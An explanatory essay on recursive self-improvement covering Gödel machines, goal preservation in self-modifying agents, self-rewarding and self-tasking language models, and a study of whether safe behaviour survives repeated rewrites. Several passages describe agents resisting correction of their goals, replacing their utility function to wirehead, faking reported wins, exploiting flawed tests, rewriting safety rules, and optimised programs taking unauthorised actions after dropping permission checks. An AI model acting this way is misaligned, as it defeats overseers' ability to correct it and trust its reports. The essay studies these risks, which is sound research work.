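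His self-reproducing machine has three parts and a tape. The constructor builds whatever machine the tape describes, out of loose components. The copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it. The controller runs the copier, then the constructor, and then attaches the copied tape to the new machine. If the tape describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, the new machine is a complete copy of the old one, including the tape. The tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, because the machine reads it once as instructions and copies it once as a string of symbols.

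The machine can also have a fourth part that does something else and is described on the tape too. A random change to that part's description passes to all later machines, and some such changes will be useful. A random change to the copier's description will usually end the line of descent. Over many generations, the machines can come to do things that the first one could not. This doesn't conflict with the bound on closed programs, since the random changes come from outside. However, self-reproduction alone isn't enough for complexity to start growing. Zhang and colleagues mention later designs that reproduce with much simpler machinery because they can build only copies of themselves.

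Good kept the idea of explosive improvement but left out the physical parts in his loop of machines designing better machines. In 1965 he defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. He wrote that the first one would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Yudkowsky's *seed AI* is an AI designed to understand and modify its own code. It doesn't need to surpass people at everything to start, only to be good enough at improving itself that each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

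### Chalmers's induction

Neither of these gives much reason to think that the loop continues once it starts. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to give one in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Suppose people build a machine somewhat more intelligent than they are. Since it is better than people at designing machines, it can design a better one than people could, and therefore one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the new machine and each later one. By induction, the series eventually reaches a machine far more intelligent than any person, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it.

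The induction needs more than the premise that each machine can build a better one. It also depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design a successor 10% more capable than itself, capability grows about 117-fold after 50 generations. If the gains instead halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every machine still improves on its parent, but capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

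Even if the thesis is true, the conclusion is only about capability. The argument holds whether each machine writes its successor from scratch or extends its parent's code without deleting anything, so it can't show how much of the seed is left.

### How a program can get hold of its own text

A program that rewrites all of itself has to be able to work on its whole text. This looks impossible without outside help, because a finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself plus anything else. The copy would have to be shorter than the original.

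The way out is for the program to compute its own text instead of storing it. This English sentence does something similar:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who carries out the instruction will produce the instruction itself, including the quotation marks. The quoted text is printed twice, first without quotation marks and then with them, much as von Neumann's machine uses its tape twice.

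In the 1930s the logician Stephen Kleene proved that this trick is always available, whatever else the program has to do. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, states the result, Kleene's recursion theorem, as follows. Let A be any program that takes two inputs, the text of a program and some other input *w*. Then there is a program R such that, for every *w*,

R on input *w* behaves like A on input (R, *w*).

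R does the job of A, with R's own text as the thing to work on. The proof is short. Let F be a program that takes the text of any program M and writes out this two-step program:

1. Run M on M's own text, and call the output *r*.
2. Run A on *r* and *w*.

Let R be the program that F writes out when given its own text as input. The first step of R is to run F on F's own text, which by definition outputs R. So *r* is the full text of R, and in the second step R runs A on R's own text.

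There is no paradox, because R works out its own text during the first part of its run, as Fenner explains, instead of starting with it. The theorem also holds for ordinary programming languages such as C and Python. Real programs usually read their own source file from disk because that is easier, but the theorem shows that they don't have to.

If A is "write a better version of this program", then R is a program that tries to improve itself, and its success depends entirely on A. Fenner uses the same theorem to show that no program can turn every program it receives into the shortest equivalent one, so having a program's full text isn't always enough to determine how to improve it.

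A program will probably crash if it overwrites the instructions it is executing. Zhang and colleagues describe a safe way for a program to replace its own rewriting code. The program first stores the new rewriting code as data. It then changes the address at which execution starts, so that the new code takes over at the next stage. The new code can then overwrite the old code, which is now idle.

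### How a Gödel machine works

All this shows that total replacement is possible, but not that it is a good idea. The Gödel machine adds a rule for when to do it. Schmidhuber (2003) named the machine in *Gödel Machines* after Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 wrote a mathematical formula that refers to itself.

The machine's entire memory at time *t* is one string of bits, *s*(*t*). The string holds the current program *p*, the latest inputs and outputs, a clock, and some working space for proofs. At the start, *p* has two parts that share the processor. One is a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program and need not be very good. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for proofs about the machine itself. It starts from axioms, which are also part of *p* and cover these matters:

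- **Hardware:** how each instruction changes *s*. One axiom might be that the counter pointing to the next instruction goes up by one unless a certain bit calls for a jump.
- **Initial state:** what *s* contained at the start, including the original program.
- **Environment:** what people already know about how the world reacts to the machine's outputs. This may be no more than a set of possible probability distributions.
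- **Rewards and costs:** what each input is worth, and what computing and acting cost.
- **Utility:** the overall goal.

There are also standard axioms for arithmetic and probability. The usual utility function is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life at time *T*:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ],

where *r* is the reward at each time step and Env is the state of the environment.

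The machine then proceeds as follows.

1. The searcher runs many small programs called proof techniques, giving more time to shorter ones. Each builds up a proof line by line. Every line has to be an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines, or an observed fact about *s*, so a technique cannot write down an invalid proof.
2. A technique can also write a candidate program, *switchprog*, which would carry out a rewrite of *p*.
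3. The searcher checks whether the last line of the proof is a *target theorem*, which has the form

   u(switch at time t<sub>1</sub>) > u(do not switch at time t<sub>1</sub>).

4. If it is, and *t*<sub>1</sub> has not passed yet, the machine sets a single bit, the switchbit, to 1. It waits for *t*<sub>1</sub> and hands control to *switchprog*.
5. *Switchprog* may now rewrite nearly everything in *s*, including the proof searcher and the axioms.

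The right-hand side of the target theorem is the value of not switching, which means letting *p* carry on as before. Because *p* includes the proof searcher, which might find a better rewrite later, a proof of the target theorem has to show that the current rewrite is worth more than continuing to search.

The global optimality theorem adds little to this. In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, Schmidhuber (2009) states that, for any formal utility function and any consistent set of axioms, starting the current *switchprog* has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The machine therefore cannot get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one, as long as the searcher would have found the larger one soon enough to be worth the wait.

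A "globally optimal" rewrite is better than whatever this searcher would find later, but it may be far from the best possible program. If the searcher is so slow that its next good idea is a century away, a mediocre rewrite today is optimal. Literal consistency of the axioms is also too weak an assumption. Axioms that describe the wrong processor can be consistent, and the machine will then prove false things about its own future. The guarantee holds in the real world only if the axioms are true.

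### A rewrite that has to earn back its search time

Suppose a machine runs for 1,000 hours and gets one unit of reward per task. Its first solver could complete 100 tasks an hour with the whole processor, but proof search uses half, so it completes 50. At hour 200, the searcher finds a rewrite that doubles the solver's speed and shuts down the search. With the whole processor free, the new solver would complete 200 tasks an hour. Installing the rewrite takes one hour.

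If the search would never find anything else, not switching earns 50 × 800 = 40,000 over the remaining 800 hours. Switching earns 200 × 799 = 159,800, so the machine switches.

Over its whole life it does 10,000 + 159,800 = 169,800 tasks, compared with 100,000 for a machine that never searched. The search cost 10,000 tasks and was well worth it. But this depends on finding the proof early. If the proof arrives at hour *h*, the lifetime total is

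50h + 200 × (999 − h),

which drops below 100,000 when *h* is later than about 665.

A machine that finds the proof at hour 900 will still switch, because it can then complete 19,800 tasks in its last 100 hours instead of 5,000. Its lifetime total is only 64,800, far less than if it had never searched. The utility function counts only future reward, so the time already spent searching doesn't affect the decision. The optimality theorem covers the decision to switch but doesn't guarantee that the search as a whole increases the lifetime total.

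If, at hour 200, another 100 hours of search would find a rewrite that does 300 tasks an hour, waiting for it would complete 50 × 100 + 300 × 699 = 214,700 tasks, more than the 159,800 above. The target theorem for the first rewrite is then false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. The machine would do better still by installing the faster solver now, doing 100 tasks an hour while it keeps searching, and switching to the 300-task version when it finds it. That would complete 219,400 tasks, even with the time spent on two installations.

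A real machine would not know what its search was going to find. Schmidhuber replies that it only needs to know which of the two utilities is larger, not their exact values. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of some subroutine in the proof searcher is worth the negligible time the change takes. This seems right, but it also suggests that the easiest rewrites to prove worthwhile will be conservative ones, where the new code does the same thing as the old code but faster.

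### What it can rewrite and what stays

| Part | Can the machine rewrite it? |
|---|---|
| Problem solver | Yes |
| Proof searcher | Yes, and it can even delete it |
| Axioms | Yes, if it can prove from the old axioms that this is useful |
| Utility function | Yes, if the change is better according to the old function |
| Clock and input storage | No, the hardware controls these |
| How the processor carries out instructions | No, though the machine could act to build more hardware |

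The first four rows contain all the human-written software, so the text share can fall to zero. In Schmidhuber's hardware example, a machine with a 100-year life might prove that it should spend ten years building itself a faster computer.

He doesn't expect total replacement to be the usual outcome, though. In many cases, he writes, the machine will probably keep searching for proofs and only speed up some subroutines or change the order in which it tries proofs. Limited rewrites are often easier to justify than total ones. In his example, a machine-controlled agent has an empty fridge at 8 pm, and the shops close at 8:30. It can probably prove that it should leave now without working out the best route or planning tomorrow.

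He does expect most of the original software to disappear in an environment where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible. The machine may then delete its more time-consuming parts, including the proof searcher. Measured by how little of the original text remains, this would count as a success, even though the resulting program only repeats one action.

The original axioms and utility function can determine what a machine does long after their text has disappeared. Nothing forces the new program to require proofs after the first switch, but Schmidhuber argues that this need not make later changes destructive, because the machine makes the first change only after proving it useful in view of all the later changes it leads to. If the new program drops the proof requirement, the old one has already proved that dropping it was worthwhile. The machine can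 therefore have a low text share and possibly a high seed dependence.

### Do the original axioms limit every rewrite?

Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, argue that a Gödel machine remains bound to what follows logically from its starting axioms. On their account, it may replace those axioms only with theorems derivable from them, so it can never reach a way of thinking that was not already implicit at the start. This is close to Samuel's view that nothing comes out that has not been put in, applied to a machine that can rewrite every part of itself.

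Part of this rests on a misreading. Schmidhuber writes that the machine can change its axioms if the old ones imply that the change is useful. He mentions derivable theorems as an example but doesn't limit changes to them. The old axioms must imply that the rewrite is worth making, but the rewrite itself can contain any code.

The machine also learns. One of the searcher's instructions adds the current contents of some part of *s*, including inputs from outside, to the proof as a theorem. For example, a robot's axioms might allow for a fuel depot to the north or to the south. Once its camera sees the depot to the north, the robot can prove that a program that drives north is better. That conclusion did not follow from the axioms alone, and a robot that saw something else would have rewritten itself differently. With enough input, the seed's share of the information can become tiny, as it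 can for any program that takes in data.

But the axioms still determine what the machine can conclude from its observations. If they rule out a depot to the east and the machine sees one there, it has a contradiction, from which it can prove anything, including that a terrible rewrite is useful. The people who write the axioms would therefore have to be careful not to rule out anything the machine might observe. Schmidhuber points out that axioms that make only probabilistic predictions need not have this problem, because an unlikely observation doesn't contradict them.

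A harder limit is that the machine has to ignore any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove. Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber answers that if no proof exists, people can't do much either. This is unconvincing, because people adopt improvements without proof all the time. A programmer gains something by switching to a sorting routine that ran faster in tests, even though nobody has proved that it will be faster next year. Löb's theorem, another result in logic, makes it especially hard for a machine to prove that it should trust a successor that reasons with the same axioms or stronger ones.

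Hegelich and colleagues would drop the proof requirement. Each new framework would instead have to preserve the valid reasoning of the old one and settle at least one question that the old one could not decide. But an undecidable statement can be settled either way, by adding it or its negation as a new axiom, and both versions meet these conditions. Hegelich and colleagues accept that several extensions may qualify, and that the one chosen may fail or introduce new contradictions. Their proposal therefore lets a program go beyond its old axioms, but it gives up the guarantee that made the Gödel machine attractive and still needs another way to tell a good change from a bad one.

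### Are useful proofs too expensive to find?

In 2003 the usual objection was that AI systems could not prove nontrivial theorems without human help at crucial points. That description of AI is out of date, but the computation needed to search for proofs is still a serious problem. Schmidhuber replied that important proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, had already relied heavily on automated search, and that existing provers did not use his method. He added that when proofs are hard to find, people struggle to find them too.

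His method has an optimal order of complexity, which means that if some proof technique finds proofs quickly, the search takes at most a constant factor longer than that technique alone. But the constant can be enormous. Suppose the proof language has 16 instructions and the right technique is 10 instructions long. There are 16<sup>10</sup>, or about a trillion, sequences of that length, so the factor is about a trillion. If the technique needs 1,000 steps, a computer that does a billion steps a second needs up to about two weeks, give or take a small multiple. For a technique of 20 instructions, the same calculation gives 38 billion years.

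Schmidhuber describes several ways to reduce this. The searcher can keep techniques that worked before and spend half its time on extensions of the latest one. It can also speed itself up once it proves that doing so is worthwhile. Some proofs are short. For example, if a slow set-up phase earns nothing and pressing a lever earns a reward, simple axioms may give a quick proof that the machine should stop setting up and press the lever. But the searcher has to find the first useful proof before self-improvement can save any time, and in the example above it matters greatly whether the technique that produces it is 10 instructions long or 20.

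The obvious remedy is to add generally useful theorems to the axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch. Schmidhuber ends his original paper by asking which theorems people should add. Each one makes the seed larger. A Gödel machine that works within a human lifetime may need a great deal of human mathematics before it can start replacing what people wrote.

Nobody appears to have built a full Gödel machine. Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber discussed possible implementations in 2011, and in July 2026 Zhang and colleagues still described the design as notoriously difficult to implement. Among the recent systems they review, even those named after the Gödel machine, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rely on benchmark scores or statistical estimates instead of proofs.

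### A threshold for language models

In the same July 2026 preprint, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a language-model system can keep improving itself without human help only above an *introspection threshold*, a new form of von Neumann's critical size. Below the threshold, improvement stalls or errors pile up. Introspection here means the system's ability to simulate its own operation well enough to find faults and predict what a change would do, and doesn't imply feelings or consciousness.

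Their formal model is a program that uses Kleene's theorem to obtain its own text, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result, and writes a modified successor. They prove that such a program can reach any program text through a series of rewrites, with the rewriting machinery intact until the last step. In a sense this proves that the seed can disappear completely, but the proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change and a rewriting rule that goes through all possible texts in order, shortest first. Reaching a particular 100-bit text this way takes about 10<sup>30</sup> rewrites, or 40 trillion years at a billion rewrites a second. A final step then swaps in a rule that outputs the desired text. The theorem therefore shows that every part of the program can be replaced, but not that a program with a sensible rewriting rule would ever replace every part, or that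 anything would improve on the way.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a converse, that a program can modify itself completely only if it contains a description of itself and the means to expand it. The proof assumes that nobody supplies the program with its own code from outside and that the program works out each of its edits itself. Coding agents routinely violate the first assumption by reading their source files from disk. Zhang and colleagues reply, correctly, that such a system still depends on outside support, but that support may be only a file system, and it is hard to see why needing one should stop an agent from improving.

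They acknowledge that the threshold is a conjecture, and they report no new experiments. Their case that current models fall below it rests on other people's studies, which have mixed results. One study found that a model predicts its own behavior better than another model trained to predict it, which suggests that it has some information about itself that the other model lacks. Another tested 21 models on judging sentences and found no sign of this advantage. Much of the evidence that self-improvement stalls after a few rounds is from 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

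Zhang and colleagues' structural argument is better. By their standard, an agent that rewrites its whole scaffold but not its base model has made only a partial rewrite. The model's weights are far too large for it to read at once, and Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that any deployed model can inspect and control its own weights.

On this view, a program that can rewrite all of its text can also rewrite any safety rule in that text, along with the code that enforces the rule. A rule that has to last must therefore be somewhere the program cannot write to, such as in the hardware or in an outside test that decides which versions may run.

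## The view that the code can go but the objective stays

People who hold the third view accept that a program can overwrite its own goal, but they think a competent program would have no reason to do it. If they are right, the goal would be the last human contribution to disappear.

Stephen Omohundro made the best-known case for this view in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Suppose a program manages a library and chooses its rewrites by how many books it expects them to preserve. It accepts a rewrite that speeds up the catalogue, because that frees time for repairs. It rejects a rewrite that would give it the goal of emptying the shelves, because it judges the rewrite by its present goal and expects it to preserve fewer books. The next version has the same goal and therefore the same reason to keep it.

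Omohundro allowed for exceptions, in which a program could serve its original objective better by giving up part of it. In a conflict with an opponent that can read its code, for example, a program might do better by making itself value revenge even when revenge harms its other goals, because its threats would then be credible.

### Whether the goal has to be protected code

Yampolskiy's question about unchanging segments mainly concerned a program's encoded goals and its verification module. He expects a self-improving AI to remove human-programmed constraints as it becomes more rational. He also reports the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's worry that no higher module checks the structures at the top of such a system, so it is hard to say how the system could evaluate a change to them. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, makes a related point in abstract algebra. He argues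 that modification always depends on something outside the operation, and that the usual picture of self-reference breaks down once the modification changes that too.

Omohundro's argument doesn't require any protected text, though. The library program could translate its goal from Python into C, or compress it, without changing which outcomes it prefers. Protecting the text isn't enough either, because a rewritten program might stop reading the file that contains the goal. The program's way of ranking outcomes has to survive, as in the Gödel machine, which may rewrite its utility function if the change scores higher under the old one.

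### Three ways to value a change of goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, the agent chooses two things at every step, an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. It can make any change at any time. It values a choice as

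expected score of this step + γ × value of what follows,

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. A bug in the interface lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the agent averages 0.6 per step while it tries to win but would average 0.1 if it stopped trying. A constant score of *x* per step is worth *x*/(1 − 0.9), or 10*x*. The three kinds of agent then value the command as follows.

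| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects its later moves to follow | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future utility function | either policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its current utility function | its current policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its current utility function | the policy it will really have | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent enters the command. From then on every situation is perfect by its own standard, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving so that nobody can change the function back. The ignorant agent doesn't realise that a new goal would change how it plays, so it is indifferent to the change and may make it by accident. The realistic agent sees that its successor would play badly, so it leaves the goal alone.

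Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing perfectly, every version it turns itself into will also choose perfectly by the *original* utility function. Choosing a successor is part of choosing an action. A successor that would act worse in some situation it might meet has a lower expected value, so a perfect chooser doesn't pick it. The same reasoning applies to each successor's own choice.

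Bill Hibbard had already proved, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent which modifies itself only for a strict gain will not change its utility function. The later theorem also covers ties, where a rewrite makes no difference to the expected score. This matters for the seed program because an agent that may accept ties can replace all its code with different code that acts equally well. The new code need not contain the utility function in any recognisable form, and could be just a table of good moves.

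The result is nearly a tautology, as Everitt and colleagues admit about part of it. It also has drawbacks. If people wrote the wrong goal, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they wanted the goal to develop as the agent learned more, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. The theorem covers only changes to the utility function, so the chess agent could still leave its goal untouched and tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

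### An agent that is paid to become worse

An agent can also keep its goal and lose nearly everything else. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) introduced the Simpleton Gambit, a test in which an agent has to decide whether to modify itself to its own detriment. In the version that LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes, an agent that maximises utility accepts the modification because it brings a higher reward than the agent could earn in any other way, even though afterwards the agent can only ever take one default action.

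With the numbers above, an agent that earns 0.6 per step has prospects worth 6. An offer of 1 per step forever is worth 10, so the agent accepts and becomes a simpleton. If the offer might be false and leave the simpleton with nothing, the agent should still accept as long as it thinks the offer is more than 60% likely to be real. Its objective, in the sense of maximising reward, survives the change, but the agent loses the abilities that people hoped the objective would produce.

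In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau also consider four kinds of agent that can control their own inputs through a "delusion box". The box undermines the utility functions of the agents that seek reward, pursue a goal or try to predict their inputs. Only the agent that seeks knowledge behaves as intended. Orseau's explanation, in MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), is that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge. So how well an objective lasts depends partly on what it refers to.

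### Small errors in choosing

The theorem about realistic agents assumes perfect choices, which no real program makes. One might expect a nearly perfect agent to keep its goal nearly intact. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that this can fail badly. If each choice falls short of the best one by at most ε, the loss after *t* steps can be as large as

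min( ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>, 1/(1 − γ) ),

up to a constant factor. The second term is all the value there is to lose.

If γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the total at stake is 10, and the possible loss grows from 0.01 at the first step to about 1 at step 45 and the full 10 by step 67. It grows because the agent discounts the future, so a loss of 10 that is 66 steps away counts as only 10 × 0.9<sup>66</sup>, or just under 0.01, today. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 can therefore adopt a rewrite that ruins it later. With γ = 0.99, the total at stake is larger, but the possible loss takes about 900 steps to reach it.

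Errors in what the agent knows or values have a different effect. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by at most ε, its loss is at most about 2ε/(1 − γ) however long it runs, which is 0.2 in the first example. The agent preserves the goal it has, so it has no reason to make a slightly wrong goal worse.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do this badly. Their model also leaves out people who might notice the problem and correct the agent. But it shows that Omohundro's argument gives no guarantee for programs that are merely very good at choosing.

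### What a fixed objective cannot select for

If the objective does survive, it limits how far the rewriting can go. Yampolskiy's example is checkers, which computers have solved. Once a program plays perfectly, no rewrite can improve its results. If the objective also rewards speed, rewrites can still make the program faster for a while, but eventually those gains run out too. The program may still contain plenty of its seed code at that point, and replacing more of it would not serve the objective any better.

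An evaluator also cannot reward qualities it doesn't measure. If a test suite checks only whether answers are correct, a rewrite that makes the program unreadable to people scores the same as one that keeps it clear, so readability can disappear over many rounds without the score falling. Yampolskiy adds that most changes are trade-offs. If one version is better at chess and another at poker, somebody has to decide how much each game matters before either can count as an improvement.

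Imperfect scores cause more trouble the harder a program searches for high ones. In a mild case, a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error in the test, both normally distributed and equally variable. On average, only half of the highest-scoring candidate's lead over the average candidate then reflects higher quality. Trying more candidates still raises quality, but only half as much as it raises the score.

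The problem is worse if the test has a flaw that a rare rewrite can exploit. Suppose one rewrite in 500 exploits it and scores 100 with a true quality of 40. All the others score their true quality, which is spread evenly between 50 and 90. The program tries some number of rewrites and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Rewrites tried | Chance that an exploit wins | Average score of the winner | Average true quality |
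|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 87 | 85 |
| 100 | 18% | 91 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 99 | 47 |

Trying a hundred times as many rewrites raises the score by 12 points and lowers the quality by 38. Running the test again wouldn't help, because the exploit works every time. This meets the definition of objective retention, since the function that people wrote still determines the winner, but that function may not capture what they wanted.

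### Searching for novelty

If fixed goals are limiting, one could try to do without them. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley did this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), where they evolved controllers for a simulated robot in two mazes. When they selected robots that got close to the exit, evolution solved the harder maze in only 3 of 40 runs, because the robots got stuck in dead ends near the exit. When they instead selected robots that ended up somewhere earlier robots had not, evolution solved it in 39 of 40.

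This removes the goal of reaching the exit, but people still wrote a rule for success, which measures how far a robot's final position is from those of other robots. A robot that reached a familiar place by a new route would get no credit for the route. If Lehman and Stanley had compared routes instead, evolution would have kept different robots.

### Models that grade their own answers

A language model can also take over the grading. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 write several answers to each prompt and then grade them out of five. They trained the next version to prefer the answers with higher grades, and that version did the grading in the next round. After two such rounds, an automatic judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's about 20% of the time, up from about 10%.

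The human-written rule here is the marking scheme, a prompt that explains what earns each of the five points. Its text stays the same, but each new model may apply it differently. This challenges the idea that the objective stays more seriously than novelty search does, because the standard could drift without anyone editing it. If a model started to treat length as helpfulness, its successors would learn to write longer answers and perhaps to reward length even more. The automatic judge was outside the loop, so it could reveal this drift only if it didn't also favor longer answers.

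### Models that set their own tasks

Two systems from 2025 go further by having the model invent its own problems. In *Absolute Zero*, by Zhao and colleagues, a single model writes short Python tasks and then tries to solve them. In each task, the model must predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter checks the answers.

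The model also gets a reward for setting good tasks. If it solves a task in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the reward for setting the task is 1 − *p*, except that a task it never solves earns nothing. A task solved in 2 of 8 attempts earns 0.75, and one solved in 7 of 8 earns 0.125. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters this way. Their average scores on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the larger two kept improving.

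*R-Zero*, by Huang and colleagues, uses two copies of a model, one to set questions and one to answer them. There is no interpreter. The second copy answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If a share *p* of the answers agree with the most common one, the first copy's basic reward is

1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|,

which is highest when the second copy is split evenly. A model with 4 billion parameters gained about 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks. But as the questions got harder, the "correct" answers got less reliable. About 79% of them were right in the first round and 63% in the third. A loop that trains on its own majority opinion has no way to correct this.

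In both systems the model generates the curriculum, so people don't need to supply problems. But people still decided that a good task is one of intermediate difficulty. They also decided that the interpreter determines which answers are correct in *Absolute Zero*, and that a majority vote does in *R-Zero*. As in Go self-play, people wrote the rules for what counts as an improvement.

The program could also rewrite these rules, but it would then need some way to choose between the old rule and a new one. If it chooses by a further rule that people wrote, the human objective is now in that rule. The objective can disappear if the program chooses without any rule, but then nothing makes the later versions better. A harder case is a rule that changes gradually through error or reinterpretation, as the marking scheme might.

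### Whether safe behaviour survives

An objective usually includes conditions as well as a score to maximise. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one such condition, that a program must never act without permission, still holds when a language model keeps rewriting the program to make it cheaper to run.

Each series of rewrites starts from a correct program, the founder. In every generation a language model writes two new versions, and only versions that pass a set of tests are eligible to run. In one experiment the founder requests permission before every action, which uses 12 units, while the action itself uses 1. A rewritten version passes all the tests but uses 1 unit instead of 12 for the permission step, because it reuses the earlier permission and only checks whether the user's access token has changed.

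After four generations, the experimenters changed the environment so that someone further up the chain could withdraw permission without changing the token. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 then took unauthorised actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to fail by not doing things they were allowed to do, while Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. The founder stayed correct in all 72 series because it still checked for permission.

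The old programs were then hard to get rid of when selection relied on old scores. In a second experiment with 48 series, selection still chose an unsafe program in 22 of them after 100 rewrites, although the archive contained a correct one every time. Selecting by fresh scores gave a correct program in all 48 series on the main tests, but 6 of the 48 were still unsafe on separate tests with new combinations of events.

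The seed program was also useful for repairs. Zhang and colleagues took 42 programs that had become unsafe and gave language models six generations to fix them. When the models edited the latest version, 14 programs were still unsafe at the end, compared with only one when they edited the seed program. Safety didn't prevent useful improvement, either. In the main experiment, testing every version fully, or going back to an earlier version that passed the current tests, led to fully correct programs that needed over 43% fewer resources to run on average, not counting the testing.

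The study held fixed most of what this view is about. The language models that rewrote the program never changed, and people supplied the permission rules, the tests and a correct founder. The study therefore does not establish whether a program free to rewrite the rules would keep them. It does show that a program can stop meeting a condition whose wording hasn't changed, because the tests used to check that condition have gone out of date. It also gives people a practical reason to keep a complete copy of the seed, even if none of its lines are still running.

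### How one could tell that the objective had changed

A late version can do badly by the original objective without having acquired a new one. It may be making mistakes, or it may be using outdated scores, as in the permission experiments. Selection in those experiments changed as soon as the scores were updated, so the human-written standard still determined the selection.

A better test is to keep a copy of the original evaluator where the program can't change it. The tester then gives a later version of the program many pairs of possible rewrites, with accurate and current information about both, and records which it keeps. If its choices match the original evaluator's only about half the time, the original objective no longer explains them. If they nearly always differ, and in a consistent direction, the program is probably selecting for something else.

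Agreement is harder to interpret, because two different objectives can lead to the same rewrites for a long time. A program that maximises profit and one that maximises customer satisfaction may make the same changes until a possible change would raise profit but lower satisfaction, or the reverse. The test pairs should therefore include such conflicts. One can also edit the human-written objective, for example by reversing its ranking of two outcomes, and see whether the system starts to keep different rewrites. If the system can read the new objective and its choices do not change, the human-written objective no longer determines which rewrites it keeps, even if the text is still in the file.

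## The view that self-programming slows to a stop

A program may run out of worthwhile changes even if it has a sound goal and is free to rewrite anything. People who hold the last of the four views expect this to happen before the seed becomes negligible. The oldest evidence is a series of programs whose self-improvement seemed to be accelerating but then stalled.

### EURISKO and the bootstrap fallacy

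In the 1970s and 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote two programs that searched for new ideas with heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM looked for interesting concepts in mathematics. EURISKO, its successor, could also study and change its own heuristics, so it rewrote part of its own search method. Hall (2007) says in *Self-improving AI* that these programs came closest to the kind of learning AI researchers had wanted. Both appeared to work well for a while, but then their progress slowed to a stop.

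After decades of similar disappointments, many researchers called the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the *bootstrap fallacy*. Hall accepted that experience up to 2007 supported their view. He says the trouble is that every discovery gives a program more material to search through. Suppose a program looks for new ideas by trying every ordered combination of three old ones. With 10 ideas there are 1,000 combinations, and with 100 there are a million. Unless the number of useful combinations grows as fast, each discovery takes longer than the one before.

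Hall also considers an argument from inductive bias, the assumptions a learner makes before it sees any data. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, and the learner is likely to get stuck at a local maximum, where every small change to its program makes it worse even though much better programs exist. A learner with a weak bias is too slow for all but small problems.

Hall nevertheless suggested that there may be a threshold, which he called universality, above which a learner can improve without limit. He placed chimpanzees below it, since they would never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, and thought a single average person may be just below it too. But the scientific community has replaced its own basic theories several times, and he saw no upper bound on what it can learn. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement would require a community of AIs, each as capable as a research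 scientist.

Hall expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but programming is one of the things language models do best. He also doesn't account for the enormous growth in the number of scientists, so his argument from science doesn't show that a community of fixed size could keep up the pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors that steady progress has required more and more research effort.

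A self-programming system could provide that extra effort itself by running more copies of itself or improved versions. Whether this would be enough depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

### Gains that shrink with each pass

In Yampolskiy's illustrative figures, an optimising compiler run on itself gets 20% faster on the first pass and 3% faster on the second. If every gain is 15% of the one before, as 3 is of 20, the next two gains are 0.45% and 0.07%. The compiler's speed settles near

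1.2 × 1.03 × 1.0045 × 1.0007 × … ≈ 1.24

times the original.

Real compilers can stop even sooner, because a faster version of the same compiler turns the same source into the same binary. Developers of GCC, the standard GNU compiler, use this to test it by having it compile itself repeatedly and checking that the last two binaries match. Another pass can improve the compiler only if it starts from the previous pass's output instead of the original source.

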